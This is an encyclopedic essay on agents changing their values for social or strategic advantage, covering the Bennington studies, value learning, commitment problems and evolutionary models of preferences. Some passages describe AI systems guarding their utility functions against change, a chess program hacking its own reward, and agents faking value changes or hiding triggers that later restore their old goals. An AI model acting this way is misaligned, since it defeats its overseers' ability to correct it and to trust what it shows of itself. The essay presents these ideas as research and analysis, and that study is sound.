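# Socially Strategic Self-Modification: Finding a Person's Values When They May Have Changed Them for Advantage

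## Values changed to gain something from other people

Strategic self-modification is a real change in an agent's values that happens because of how others will respond to it. People hire, trust and befriend one another partly based on what they think the others want, so a person can gain by coming to want something else. The topic lies between game theory, economics and social psychology. Since about 2008 it has also come up in writing on artificial intelligence as a practical problem, because anyone trying to learn a person's values in order to serve them may find values that the person acquired because holding them brought an advantage.

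One example comes from Bennington College, then a tiny new women's college in Vermont, where the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb began teaching in 1934. Its students came from well-off and often deeply conservative families, and they arrived during the Depression, when many people were interested in radical reform. Newcomb followed them through their studies. Philip Converse reports in his biographical memoir *Theodore Mead Newcomb* that their views grew steadily more liberal, and that the women who changed most were those most involved in college affairs and most respected by their peers. When Newcomb returned to the same women around 1960, those who had become liberal at college had kept their views as firmly as those who had arrived liberal.

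The Bennington findings don't show how colleges affect students in general. Dolan (2026) reports in *The diploma divide is real* that students in a new study did move left, but by much less than most people suppose. Some Bennington students didn't change either. According to Hyman (1960), Newcomb thought group influence mattered most, but that personality determines whether someone stays loyal to the groups she inherited or moves to others. So he looked at how far each student used the college as her reference group, the group from which a person takes her standards.

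One such student, Ruth, might arrive believing that unions ruin honest firms like her father's. The women she admires support the unions, and by her third year she appears to as well. She speaks at meetings, the others elect her to committees, and she has more friends than ever.

If Ruth inherits some money and gives it to an AI system to use as she would want, the system has to do value learning, which means working out what she values from her conduct, speech or choices so that it can act on it. One part of the job is preference extraction, which means turning what is known about a mind into a definite statement of what it prefers. (LessWrong's *Preference* (2012), an entry in an online forum's reference pages, uses "extraction" differently, for collecting preferences from a user, for instance by question and answer, before any modelling begins.) The target is the set of values that the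 system's designers want it to find.

The definite statement often takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose Ruth's function gives 10 to the money reaching a strike fund, 4 to its staying in the family firm and 0 to its getting lost. The system can then also weigh risks for her. An even chance of 10 or 0 averages 5, which is more than the 4 she would get for certain. Nobody has such a table in her head, but the AI researcher Steve Omohundro explains why economists use utility functions anyway in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk. An agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and get nothing for them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in a circle without ending up anywhere better.

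### Four histories behind the same opinions

Ruth may be lying. She may share her father's views and say otherwise because it gets her invited to things. This would be preference falsification, in which social pressure leads people to state or act out preferences they do not hold. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, discussed people who conform outwardly to a group's norms without accepting them, and noted that psychologists knew little about the link between conformity and actual changes of attitude. If Ruth is lying, she would vote her father's way in a secret ballot and be appalled to learn that her inheritance had gone to a strike fund. Her case would be easy in principle, though it may not be in practice, because the values to find are the ones she already holds and hides.

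Ruth may instead be deceiving herself. Self-deception means sincerely believing something false about oneself, here about what one values. Ruth believes that she cares about striking miners, but she really cares about her standing among women who do. The difference shows only when helping the miners would not improve her standing. If a strike needs help that nobody at college will ever hear of, for example, Ruth finds that she is busy that week. MacKenzie, in *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure*, calls the relation between self-deception and our values tragic, because what we value motivates the deception, which then prevents us from valuing it properly. Ruth wants her friends' respect, but she cannot honestly weigh it against anything else because she does not know that she wants it.

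A third Ruth has really changed, and she changed because it benefited her. She now cares about the miners and makes considerable sacrifices for them, sending them money anonymously and arguing with her father over them at Christmas. But her concern grew because it was admired, and if the same women had admired horsemanship, she would now love horses. This is strategic self-modification. Her original values are the ones she had on arrival, and her adopted values are the ones she has now. This can happen without her planning it. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes an agent whose conscious part loves number theory for its own sake because an unconscious part that seeks status gave it that love.

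Finally, the people around her may have changed her values without her seeking any advantage. She spent three years among people who talked about wages and evictions, and may have come to share their concerns. In that case, her views would have changed just as much if nobody at Bennington had noticed or cared what she thought.

A secret ballot would expose the liar, and a choice to make a sacrifice that no one else will hear about would probably expose the self-deceiver. Neither test would distinguish the Ruth who changed her values for advantage from the Ruth whose values changed because of the people around her. These two can have all the same beliefs and desires now. They differ in how they came to have them, and in what would have happened if people at the college had admired different things.

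Newcomb's results have the same limit. The women kept their new views for some 25 years, which counts against lying, since the reward for pretending to classmates mostly ends at graduation (though later friends may have rewarded the same opinions). But this does not show whether they changed to gain something or because of the company they kept. The link between change and respect may be evidence that they changed for advantage, but women deeply involved in college life also heard the new views discussed more often, and they may have won respect for other reasons. Most real converts presumably change for a mixture of these reasons.

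We could also be wrong that Ruth's values changed at all. In *Self-Management*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2021) discusses Aesop's fox, who disparages the grapes he cannot reach. Depending on the version of the fable, the fox has changed his tastes, his beliefs, or how he frames the situation. Similarly, Ruth may have always wanted her home town to prosper and later come to believe that unions help. Only a change in what she wants for its own sake counts as a change of values here.

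### Why an agent normally protects its goals

It may seem odd for an agent to let its values change for gain, since the gain would go to somebody with different values. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008) gave this argument its standard form. The paper is about advanced AI systems, but the argument applies to any agent that has goals and can foresee the results of its actions.

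Such an agent can treat altering itself as one more action and predict the results. If it altered its goals, its future self would work for the new ones. The agent can only judge that prospect by the goals it holds now, so a future self that works for something else is nearly always a loss. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to love burning them. Before the change, the agent would foresee destroying the thing it cares about most, even though its altered self would be quite content. The paper's full text, reprinted in Polish as Omohundro (2024), adds that such a fate could be far worse than death, and that systems would therefore go to great lengths to guard their utility functions, by keeping copies in several places and using encryption to detect tampering.

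In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and restricts it to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. Subgoals should change as the agent learns. If Ruth wanted weak unions only as a means to a prosperous town, she can change her mind in response to evidence and has no reason to protect that goal.

The strength of the argument is open to dispute. *The Basic AI Drives* covers several tendencies besides goal protection. *AI prediction case study 5* assesses the whole thesis and distinguishes the claim that a generic AI design *could* end up with these drives from the stronger claim that it very likely *would*. According to this assessment, Omohundro provides strong evidence for the weaker claim.

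Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and looked for the places where it breaks. In their model an agent acts step by step, and any action may also rewrite its utility function. They proved that the outcome depends on how the agent scores its options. The agent that behaves as Omohundro expects uses this rule, where u is its *current* utility function and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future:

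value of an action = expected [ u(what happens next) + γ × (value, still by u, of what the altered self will go on to do) ]

An agent that scores this way makes only harmless changes to itself, and its later versions still act as well as possible by the original u. This protection fails if the agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have *then*, because its best move is to adopt one that gives everything the top score. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, uses it to set its own utility permanently to 1, and has no further reason to win at chess. The protection also fails if the agent ignores the fact that its altered self will choose its later actions. Self-modification then makes no difference to its scores, so it may damage itself by accident.

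The proof also assumes that what the agent perceives of the world cannot depend on its self-modifications, which Everitt and colleagues describe as a mainly technical assumption. It is reasonable for a program alone with a chessboard, but it fails for Ruth because how her classmates treat her depends on what she values.

### When others can see the change

Omohundro himself listed three exceptions to goal protection. The first is a utility function that refers to itself. If an agent wants to keep its stored utility function at zero for as long as possible, it can only succeed by rewriting that function, and then it has no reason to do anything. The second is a utility function that takes up a lot of storage. An agent might delete a part that it never expects to need. He thought both were unlikely in practice.

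He credited the remaining exception to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, an agent may be able to protect itself by adding a term to its utility function that values retaliation against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then showing the new function to its opponent. Before the change, a threat to retaliate was not credible, because retaliating after the harm was done would only have added to the agent's losses. After the change, the opponent can see that the agent would retaliate, and so may not attack. The agent then serves its original goals better because it no longer pursues only those goals. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe a parallel case in which an agent acquires an intrinsic dislike of giving in to blackmail, and blackmailers who can observe the dislike have less reason to try.

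An agent can sometimes keep its old goals and simply behave as the new ones would require. But an agent that only plans to retaliate will reconsider when the time comes, and an opponent who can tell what it wants will know that. Because the opponent responds to the goal itself, the agent must change the goal to get the response.

Bostrom extended the exception beyond threats. Others may use an agent's goals to predict its behaviour, and a partner who cannot trust it will refuse deals that would benefit both. Such an agent might therefore adopt keeping its past commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Others may also have preferences about what an agent wants. Ruth's classmates may trust her not to break ranks if she cares about the miners, and they may also like her better for it. If Ruth arrives wanting friends and a place in the world much more than she wants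 weak unions, coming to care about the miners can be worthwhile by the values she arrived with, provided that friendship advances those values more than her later donations to strike funds set them back.

People rarely make such a bargain on purpose. Miller and Yampolskiy note that people generally cannot change their preferences much, and Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are. He does give one everyday example that comes close to deliberately changing one's values. People choose to have a child while predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they may not care much for children at the time.

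### The difficulty for a value learner

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Given a record of what the agent did in various situations, these methods look for the goals that would make those choices sensible.

It would correctly find that the Ruth who changed for advantage values the miners' cause. Her private donations and her quarrels at home support that conclusion, and she would say the same if asked. Much of the worry about value learning concerns people whose words and deeds disagree. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a blog post, points out that a learner could then take either the words or the deeds for the true preferences, depending on how it models human rationality. Ruth's words and deeds agree, because she sincerely holds the values she adopted and acts on them when doing so is to her disadvantage. She holds them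 because they once brought her friends.

The system entrusted with her inheritance must still decide what to do with it. If it sends the money to the strike fund, it serves a concern that she acquired to be accepted by a circle of friends, and that her original self would have seen as a drawback. If it keeps the money in the firm, it overrules what she sincerely wants as an adult in favour of what she wanted at eighteen. More data about her present mind would not help, because both options fit the same account of it and differ only on which values are the target. The course materials for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* treat the decision to override someone's stated preferences as a value choice that designers cannot avoid making, knowingly or not.

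## When changing one's own values pays

Ruth's classmates treated her better because of what she had come to want. Economists and philosophers have studied the commitment problem, a more general situation in which wanting something different brings an advantage. An agent would gain if others believed its promise or threat, but they do not believe it because they can see that carrying it out will not be in the agent's interest when the time comes.

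David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts an example from David Hume. Two neighbouring farmers, call them Amos and Silas, would each do better harvesting together than alone. Amos's crops will be ready next week and Silas's a week after that. Amos asks for help and promises to return it. But he is selling his farm and retiring to Florida after the harvest, he is unlikely to meet anyone from the district again, and he doesn't care about Silas. Once his own crops are in, he would gain nothing by helping with Silas's. Silas can work this out, so he doesn't help Amos, and both men harvest alone.

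Threats fail in the same way. The two farms share a lane to the public road, with Silas's farm at the far end. Silas stops helping to maintain it because he expects Amos to need the lane and do the work anyway. Amos can threaten to let the lane go to ruin, but Silas knows that Amos would rather mend it alone than live without it.

### Making the promise true

The classic treatment of the problem is *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), in which the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of a founding work of game theory instead of the work itself.

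Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. He can say that he won't go higher, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Schelling's advice is to make it true by placing a binding bet with somebody else, in full view of the seller, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he will walk away.

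The seller can still find the other party to the bet and offer a modest sum to cancel it. Most of Schelling's devices have some weakness like this, because they change a person's circumstances but not his wants. But Schelling saw that a strong enough wish for revenge could also make a threat believable, and he thought this option was most readily available to people who really are vengeful.

Schelling (1960) went further in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which incorporated the earlier essay. He reported secondhand that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate, deliberately or by instinct, value systems that make them harder to threaten and better at coercing others. He concluded more generally that a person may rationally wish to be less than fully rational.

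### Guilt, anger and blushing

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) built a model in which people's tastes depend on how well those tastes solve commitment problems. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but others will trust someone they know blushes when lying. Frank's 1988 book applied the idea to emotions. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt can hold people to a bargain when they would gain by cheating, and anger can drive them to punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

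Silas can safely help Amos if Amos would be miserable in Florida at the thought of Silas's unharvested crops. In a variant of the story, Gauthier scores the outcomes for Amos as 10 if he takes help without returning it, 8 if the two help each other and 5 if he works alone. If guilt would take more than 2 points off the 10, Amos will return the help. Silas therefore offers his help, and Amos gets 8 instead of 5, even on the scale he used before he had a conscience.

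Schelling considered a harder case, in which a kidnapper would like to release his victim. She would gladly promise not to inform on him, but once she was free, nothing would make her keep the promise. Schelling suggested that she confess to a crime of her own, so that each could expose the other. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* objects that few victims have anything bad enough to confess, but adds that in ordinary life people's emotions make their commitments believable.

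For this to work, emotions have to be hard to fake. Otherwise, Frank argues, nobody would rely on them as signals. Collins has doubts, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy, and he wonders whether cheats do badly mainly because people find them out and stop dealing with them. Frank's theory allows for some cheats. They thrive when almost everyone is honest, because nobody bothers to check. If almost everyone cheats, the few honest people take great trouble to find one another and gain from trading together.

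### The constrained maximiser

Perhaps Amos could manage without a conscience. Gauthier argued that even a self-interested person can keep such a promise by reasoning differently. In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, he described a "constrained maximiser", who pursues their own aims but keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others of the same disposition, even when breaking them would be more advantageous. Others can partly detect this disposition, so they let the constrained maximiser into agreements from which they would exclude a plain maximiser. *Emotions as strategic signals*, a review article, interprets Frank's theory as a version of the same idea and describes the criticism of that idea as devastating.

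The main criticism is that a disposition can be worth having even if the acts it leads to are foolish. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines a robber who will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. This is sensible, because the robber knows what the drug does and sees that threats have become useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit argues that even this would count as rational on Gauthier's view, since it comes from a disposition that the man benefits from having. It seems better to say that he had good reason to take the drug but no reason to burn anything. Similarly, Amos may have had good reason to become a man of his word and still have no reason to spend a day on Silas's crops.

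Gauthier had already answered an earlier form of this objection. If it is always rational for Amos to do whatever benefits him most from now on, then he loses Silas's help by being rational, and he would have to make himself irrational to do better. Gauthier instead judges a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the promises it makes possible. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a rich scholar who is good at detecting intentions will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if she then intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day. If she forms the intention, the money is in her account by morning whether or not she drinks. Kavka thinks that drinking would then be irrational, which makes it hard for her to form the intention at all, but Gauthier accepts that on his view she should drink.

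Gauthier later made an exception for threats. By 1994 he thought it normally irrational to carry out a single failed threat, though a firm might still have reason to punish a rival's price cut if its general policy of doing so paid overall. Amos is better off for having promised, even after he has kept his promise, but a failed threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. Parfit argues that such exceptions are hard to limit. If people should act only on dispositions that still benefit them, Amos may drop his disposition to keep promises as soon as his own crops are in.

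A real change of values avoids most of this dispute. If Amos comes to care about Silas's harvest, he will want to help when the time comes, so nobody has to show that he should act against his own aims. The day's work is still a loss by his original values, but one worth accepting to get Silas's help.

### Three conditions

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, set out when an agent would want to make such a change. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human being's, but their conditions apply to people as well:

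1. The agent expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it changes that function.
2. It cares how other agents will act towards it.
3. Others can observe its utility function at least partly.

Whether changing one's values pays depends on the first condition, which is likely to hold when the other two do. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have no reason to change for their sake. The third condition was easy to meet at Ruth's college, which was so small that people had many chances to notice what someone cared about.

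Changing only one's behavior is not enough when others respond to one's values. Miller and colleagues describe an extreme case where a villain holds a gun to the agent's head and will shoot unless a scanner that reads utility functions shows that the agent's has changed. Silas has no scanner, but he is also responding to values, in his case to what Amos will want later.

A reputation can make changing one's values unnecessary. If Amos were staying in the district, he would help Silas in order to get help next year. But the gain from one betrayal may exceed the value of a reputation, and an agent that can change its values has less to lose, because after publicly breaking its word it can turn itself into an agent that keeps its promises.

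Having this power also creates pressure to use it. Miller and colleagues imagine a spell that forces its caster to tell the truth and that everyone recognises. Once such a spell exists, people will distrust anyone who goes to a first date or a criminal trial without casting it.

### Dividing a hundred dollars

In bargaining, changing one's own values can benefit one agent but harm a population. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must divide $100, and they get nothing if they cannot agree. One has altered itself so that it would find getting less than $80 dreadful. The other can see this and accepts $20, which is better than nothing. If both have altered themselves this way, neither gives in and both get nothing.

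We call the altered agents "hard" and the rest "ordinary". We assume that two ordinary agents split the money evenly and that every agent originally cared only about money.

| | Meeting a hard agent | Meeting an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| A hard agent gets | $0 | $80 |
| An ordinary agent gets | $20 | $50 |

Now let a large population meet in random pairs, and let s be the share of hard agents. The average payoffs are:

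hard agent: 0 × s + 80 × (1 − s) = 80(1 − s)

ordinary agent: 20 × s + 50 × (1 − s) = 50 − 30s

When nobody else is hard, an agent that becomes hard raises its average from $50 to $80. If s is the share of hard agents, hard agents average 80(1 − s) dollars and ordinary agents average 50 − 30s, so hard agents earn more until s reaches 0.6. Beyond that, they meet one another too often. At s = 0.9, they average $8 and ordinary agents average $23. If each newcomer becomes whichever type earns more, the population settles at 60 per cent hard, and everyone averages $32. Two hard agents then face each other in 36 per cent of meetings and waste the whole $100. If nobody had changed, everyone would have averaged $50.

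Schelling described the same danger among people who bargain by letter, when each signs a binding final offer before receiving the other's. The figures above assume that ordinary agents recognise a hard agent at once. Economists also have formal results for cases where preferences are hidden. Miller and colleagues also consider much fiercer competition, in which agents give up nearly all their original goals.

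### Blackmailers and enemies

Blackmail works best when the victim believes the blackmailer will do harm if she refuses and leave her alone if she pays. She may doubt both, so a blackmailer can profit by visibly coming to care about keeping his word. A likely victim can protect herself by coming to hate giving in. Schelling mentions that English law once treated buying off pirates on the coast as a grave offence, which makes sense on similar grounds.

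Such a hatred is hard to direct at the right targets. The demand for $80 looks close to blackmail, but a demand for $50 seems reasonable, and so does a barista's refusal to sell a latte for less than $3.95. Miller and colleagues add that a broad dislike of paying people off would stop an agent from bribing some of its enemies into becoming allies, which it might still want to do.

The new disposition can also be fatal. Parfit describes two men on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. The first plans to enslave the second by regularly threatening to explode a bomb, and the second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then the first man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If the second man acts on his new disposition, they both die.

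Some threats work on an agent that multiplies harms by their probabilities even though they are almost certainly empty. In Pascal's mugging, someone demands payment and threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the payment. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could defend itself by ceasing to care about such remote dangers, or by coming to want revenge on anyone who makes such a threat.

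An agent might even benefit from its enemies' attempts to harm it. Suppose a machine wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, and expects to meet agents that will want to harm it. It visibly alters itself to regard every green paperclip as a terrible harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and each one is a gain by its original values. Brer Rabbit got a similar result by begging the fox not to throw him into the briar patch where he had grown up, but he was lying, whereas the machine would be telling the truth. A helper who learned the machine's present values and destroyed the green paperclips would defeat the purpose of the change.

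### What honesty can cost

Many of these gains come from being believable, but making itself honest in everything can be a mistake for an agent. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an agent has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the agent will find out which. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, and one who knows it is weak will destroy it. An attacker who cannot tell will raid the surrounding fields, which does relatively little damage. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 7 to the agent, in that order.

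If everyone knows that the agent cannot lie, it will announce when its castle is strong and get 10. When its castle is weak, it gets 0 whether it admits this or stays silent, because the attacker knows that an agent with a strong castle would have said so. Its average is (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5. Economists use the term "unravelling" for this situation, in which staying silent no longer hides anything. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and raids the fields every time, so the agent gets 7.

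The result depends on how much damage a raid does. If a raid left the agent with 4, it would do better to be incapable of lying. But in the example, an agent has reason to acquire a dislike of breaking promises rather than a dislike of all deception, as long as others can see which it has.

### Pretending to change, and changing back

An agent that really changes its values will sometimes act against its old ones. If it could convince everyone it had changed without doing so, it would get the benefit without this drawback. Amos would do best if Silas wrongly believed that Amos had a conscience, because Amos would then get 10 instead of 8.

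Others know this, so they look for evidence that is hard to fake. An agent that has really changed wants them to find it. According to Miller and colleagues, machines might show one another their code, or submit it to a program that reveals their utility functions and nothing else. They might also rewrite themselves to be easier to understand. People have to judge one another's values from faces and conduct. Conduct can mislead, but a person faking her values must keep acting against her own interests.

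Even proof of a real change may not be enough, because the change may not last. An agent could sincerely adopt new values after hiding something that will later restore the old ones, such as a computer virus planted near its code. The reversal would have to be involuntary, because by then the agent would want to keep its new values. It would therefore spend effort looking for traps that its earlier self might have laid. In the short story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, an AGI has come to care about humanity. It doesn't remember setting such a trap, but it can't rule out that its earlier self gave it false memories, and it briefly considers destroying itself to be safe. The effort these precautions take makes changing less attractive. So does other agents' fear of a reversal, because it makes them trust the change less.

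An agent's new values may also lead it to accept further changes that its original values would condemn. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance by both coming to want the two things equally. A powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Their mixed values may favour agreeing, because the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace may outweigh the loss of every paperclip. If they agree, the former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips, although each change looked worthwhile at the time. It could have protected itself during the first change by also adopting a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss by its original values. Its ally would want this protection too, because a later change could otherwise easily erase the paperclip maximiser's new fondness for thumbtacks.

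People cannot plant a virus in their own minds, but they can arrange whom they will spend time with later. Suppose Ruth had enrolled at Bennington with a job already waiting in her father's office. She might have cared sincerely about the miners for three years and then lost that concern among her new colleagues, so her classmates would have had good reason to ask about her plans after graduation.

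## How much depends on others seeing the change

The hard bargainers who divided $100 gained only because ordinary agents could recognise them and so settled for $20. Economists have worked out what happens when people see one another's preferences perfectly, sometimes or never, mostly by studying how preferences spread through a population.

Their usual method is the indirect evolutionary approach. Individuals in the model act on their preferences and receive material payoffs, such as money, food or surviving children. Preferences that bring higher payoffs become more common. According to the survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018), the most influential early paper was by Güth and Yaari in 1992. In their simple game, two players knew each other's preferences, and a taste for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable, meaning that when nearly everyone has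 it, the few people with a different taste earn less. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) argued that people who answer harm with harm also do better, even though they retaliate too late to prevent the damage.

In these models, tastes spread through selection rather than deliberate choice. Some people happen to have a taste that helps them prosper, and others inherit it, learn it or copy it. Selection works without foresight and only on material payoff, whereas someone who changes her values on purpose judges the change by the values she started with.

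Selection and a person's own choice of preferences involve the same calculation if she originally wanted the material payoff. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, rely on this. They imagine that each player picks a preference in advance and receives whatever it goes on to earn. They prove that, under certain conditions, selection leads a population to the same preferences as this imaginary choice. So a result about which preferences earn more carries over to a person who wants money and is able to change, but a result about which preferences become common may not, because that can also depend on who meets whom.

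### Two sellers

Nora and Walter each own a mineral spring and sell water in the same town. The water costs them nothing. Every morning each decides how much to bring, without knowing what the other will bring, and the price falls as the total rises. If Nora brings q1 and Walter brings q2, the price is 1 − q1 − q2, and so:

Nora's profit = q1 × (1 − q1 − q2)

Walter's profit = q2 × (1 − q1 − q2)

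If both want only profit, each brings 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each earns 1/9, or about 0.111. Neither could earn more by bringing a different amount while the other stayed at 1/3.

Now suppose that Nora comes to love selling water for its own sake. Her utility becomes profit + t × q1, where t measures how strong this love is. Whatever Walter brings, her best amount is now (1 + t − q2)/2, and his is still (1 − q1)/2. If Walter knows what she wants, both conditions hold together only when:

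q1 = (1 + 2t)/3

q2 = (1 − t)/3

Nora brings more because she enjoys it. Walter expects this and brings less, since a full load from him would push the price down too far. The price is (1 − t)/3, which makes Nora's profit (1 + 2t)(1 − t)/9. Her profit is highest at t = 1/4, where she earns 1/8. The Nora who cared only about money would have approved of the change. She would not have approved of a passion stronger than t = 1/2, where the gain falls to zero.

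A mere announcement by Nora that she would bring 1/2 would have failed for the same reason Amos's promise did. If Walter believed her and brought 1/4, and she wanted only money, she would do best to bring 3/8 and earn about 0.141.

If Walter cannot see the change, he keeps bringing 1/3 while Nora brings more water than before, so her profit falls to about 0.095. If Walter can change too, each has a reason to keep adjusting until both have t = 1/5. Each then brings 2/5 and earns only 0.08.

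| | Nora brings | Walter brings | Nora earns | Walter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want only profit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Nora has t = 1/4 and Walter knows | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Nora has t = 1/4 and Walter does not know | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.095 | 0.069 |
| Both have t = 1/5 and both know | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

Firms can do the same thing through strategic delegation, without anybody changing their own mind. In a model that Fershtman and Judd published in 1987, which Alger and Weibull work through, two owners who want only profit each hire a manager and choose what to pay the manager for. An owner who adds a bonus for sales gets a manager who acts like the Nora who loves selling water, and the rival firm, which knows the contract, produces less. Both owners end up offering such a bonus, and both earn less than if neither had. If the highest price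 anyone would pay exceeds the cost of a unit by 1, the bonus has the same effect as t = 1/5. When production is very cheap, the best contract gives profit a negative weight. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms which don't come close to maximising profit are unlikely to last, but in this model the firm that lasts may be the one whose manager is aiming at something other than profit.

### Why a little distortion nearly always pays

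*What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2003) proved that the water market's result is typical. It separates two effects of wanting something other than one's real payoff. The direct effect is that one acts differently, which lowers that payoff. The indirect effect is that others see what one wants and act differently too.

For a small distortion, the direct effect is tiny. Nora was already bringing the amount that maximised her profit, and near the top of a hill the ground is almost flat. When Walter doesn't react, her profit is 1/9 − t²/4, so a love of t = 0.01 costs her 0.000025. Walter's reaction to the same small change is worth about 0.0011 to her, more than forty times as much. In general:

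change in profit = (effect of her amount on her profit) × (change in her amount) + (effect of his amount on her profit) × (change in his amount)

For Nora, starting from no distortion, this is 0 × 2/3 + (−1/3) × (−1/3) = 1/9 for each unit of t. The first product is zero for anyone who was already doing the best she could. The second is zero only by coincidence or when people's actions don't affect one another.

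This leads to the theorem that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion, some degree of it raises a person's real payoff. So as long as the distortion can arise and others can see it, selection cannot settle on a population that simply maximises payoffs. The degree that helps may be negative. If the distortion is a concern for the other person's profit, the theorem implies that Nora gains from either altruism or spite, but it doesn't determine which. The proof also requires actions that people can vary by small amounts. Someone who must either cooperate or defect may act the same with a slight distortion as without it, which leaves others with nothing to react to.

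Whether altruism or spite is advantageous depends on how one person's effort affects the value of the other's. Altruism is advantageous when one person's effort makes the other's more worthwhile, because working harder then leads one's partner to work harder too. If it makes the other's effort less worthwhile, as in the water market, spite is advantageous instead. Alger and Weibull suggest that people who lived by hunting big game together could therefore have evolved more altruism than people who gathered scarce roots and berries.

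### It matters which preferences can arise

The two sellers ended up at t = 1/5 because a love of output was the only new taste available. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, gives a formula of Possajennikov's that covers this market. If the available taste had been spite instead, each seller would have come to put a weight of −1/3 on the other's profit, and so would give up a dollar to make the other lose anything over three. Each would then earn about 0.094, which, oddly, is more than each earns when both love output.

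If any preference can arise, neither outcome lasts. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied games with a limited number of actions and let every possible utility function compete. They found that when people see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other behaviour would give everyone more if all adopted it. Inefficient outcomes fail because of what economists call the secret handshake. Suppose that all sellers have t = 1/5 and earn 0.08. A few newcomers appear who bring 2/5 when they face an ordinary seller, but only 1/4 when they recognise another newcomer. They earn 0.08 against ordinary sellers, the same as everybody else, and 0.125 against each other, so they spread.

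But efficiency isn't enough to make a population stable. A visible bully can invade an efficient one if others give way to him. Alger and Weibull describe games in which bullies and ordinary self-interested people coexist, much as the hard and ordinary bargainers did.

When nobody can see anyone's preferences, however, Dekel and colleagues found that a stable population must behave in a way that would make sense if everyone wanted only the material payoff, with each person doing the best they can against the rest. Nora's love of selling water would then die out.

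DiGiovanni and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk point out that these models leave out people who do the same thing every time, whatever the other person wants. A seller who always brings the same amount doesn't need a taste, and once such people can arise, altruism and spite are no longer the only stable outcomes. If thinking takes effort, the simple habit wins, at least for people who play only one game. But people play many games, and each would need its own habit. In their simulations, a general taste such as altruism wins again once keeping a separate rule for every game takes enough effort. The effort of thinking may also keep out the secret handshake, since mimicking one group and recognising another takes some cleverness.

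This seems the right way to reconcile the two theorems. Heifetz and colleagues show that a population is unlikely to settle on plain payoff-seeking when its members can see what others want. The preferences it does settle on depend on which other preferences its members can acquire.

### Seeing a little

Real people are neither transparent nor opaque. Heifetz and colleagues considered a population of sellers who see each other's preferences in only some of their meetings. Their formula is for goods that are not quite interchangeable. Extended to identical water, with h as the share of meetings in which preferences are visible, it gives this for the taste on which the population settles:

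t = 2h/(9 + h)

With full visibility the taste is 1/5, as before. It falls to about 0.105 if sellers see each other's preferences half the time, and to about 0.022 if they see them a tenth of the time. It disappears only if they never see them. Some distortion also survives if sellers always see each other's preferences but with a slight error, provided the error is bounded.

Things are less smooth in the games that Dekel and colleagues studied. Suppose that people choose between two cafés. A pair who both go to the better one get 2 each, a pair who both go to the worse one get 1 each, and people who miss each other get nothing. If nobody can see preferences, a whole town can be stuck at the worse café, since anyone who tries the other one sits there alone. Yet even a small chance of recognition can upset an arrangement like this. Newcomers go to the worse café with everyone else, and on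 the rare occasions when two of them recognise each other they go to the better one. (The recognition has to be mutual, or one of them will be sitting alone after all.)

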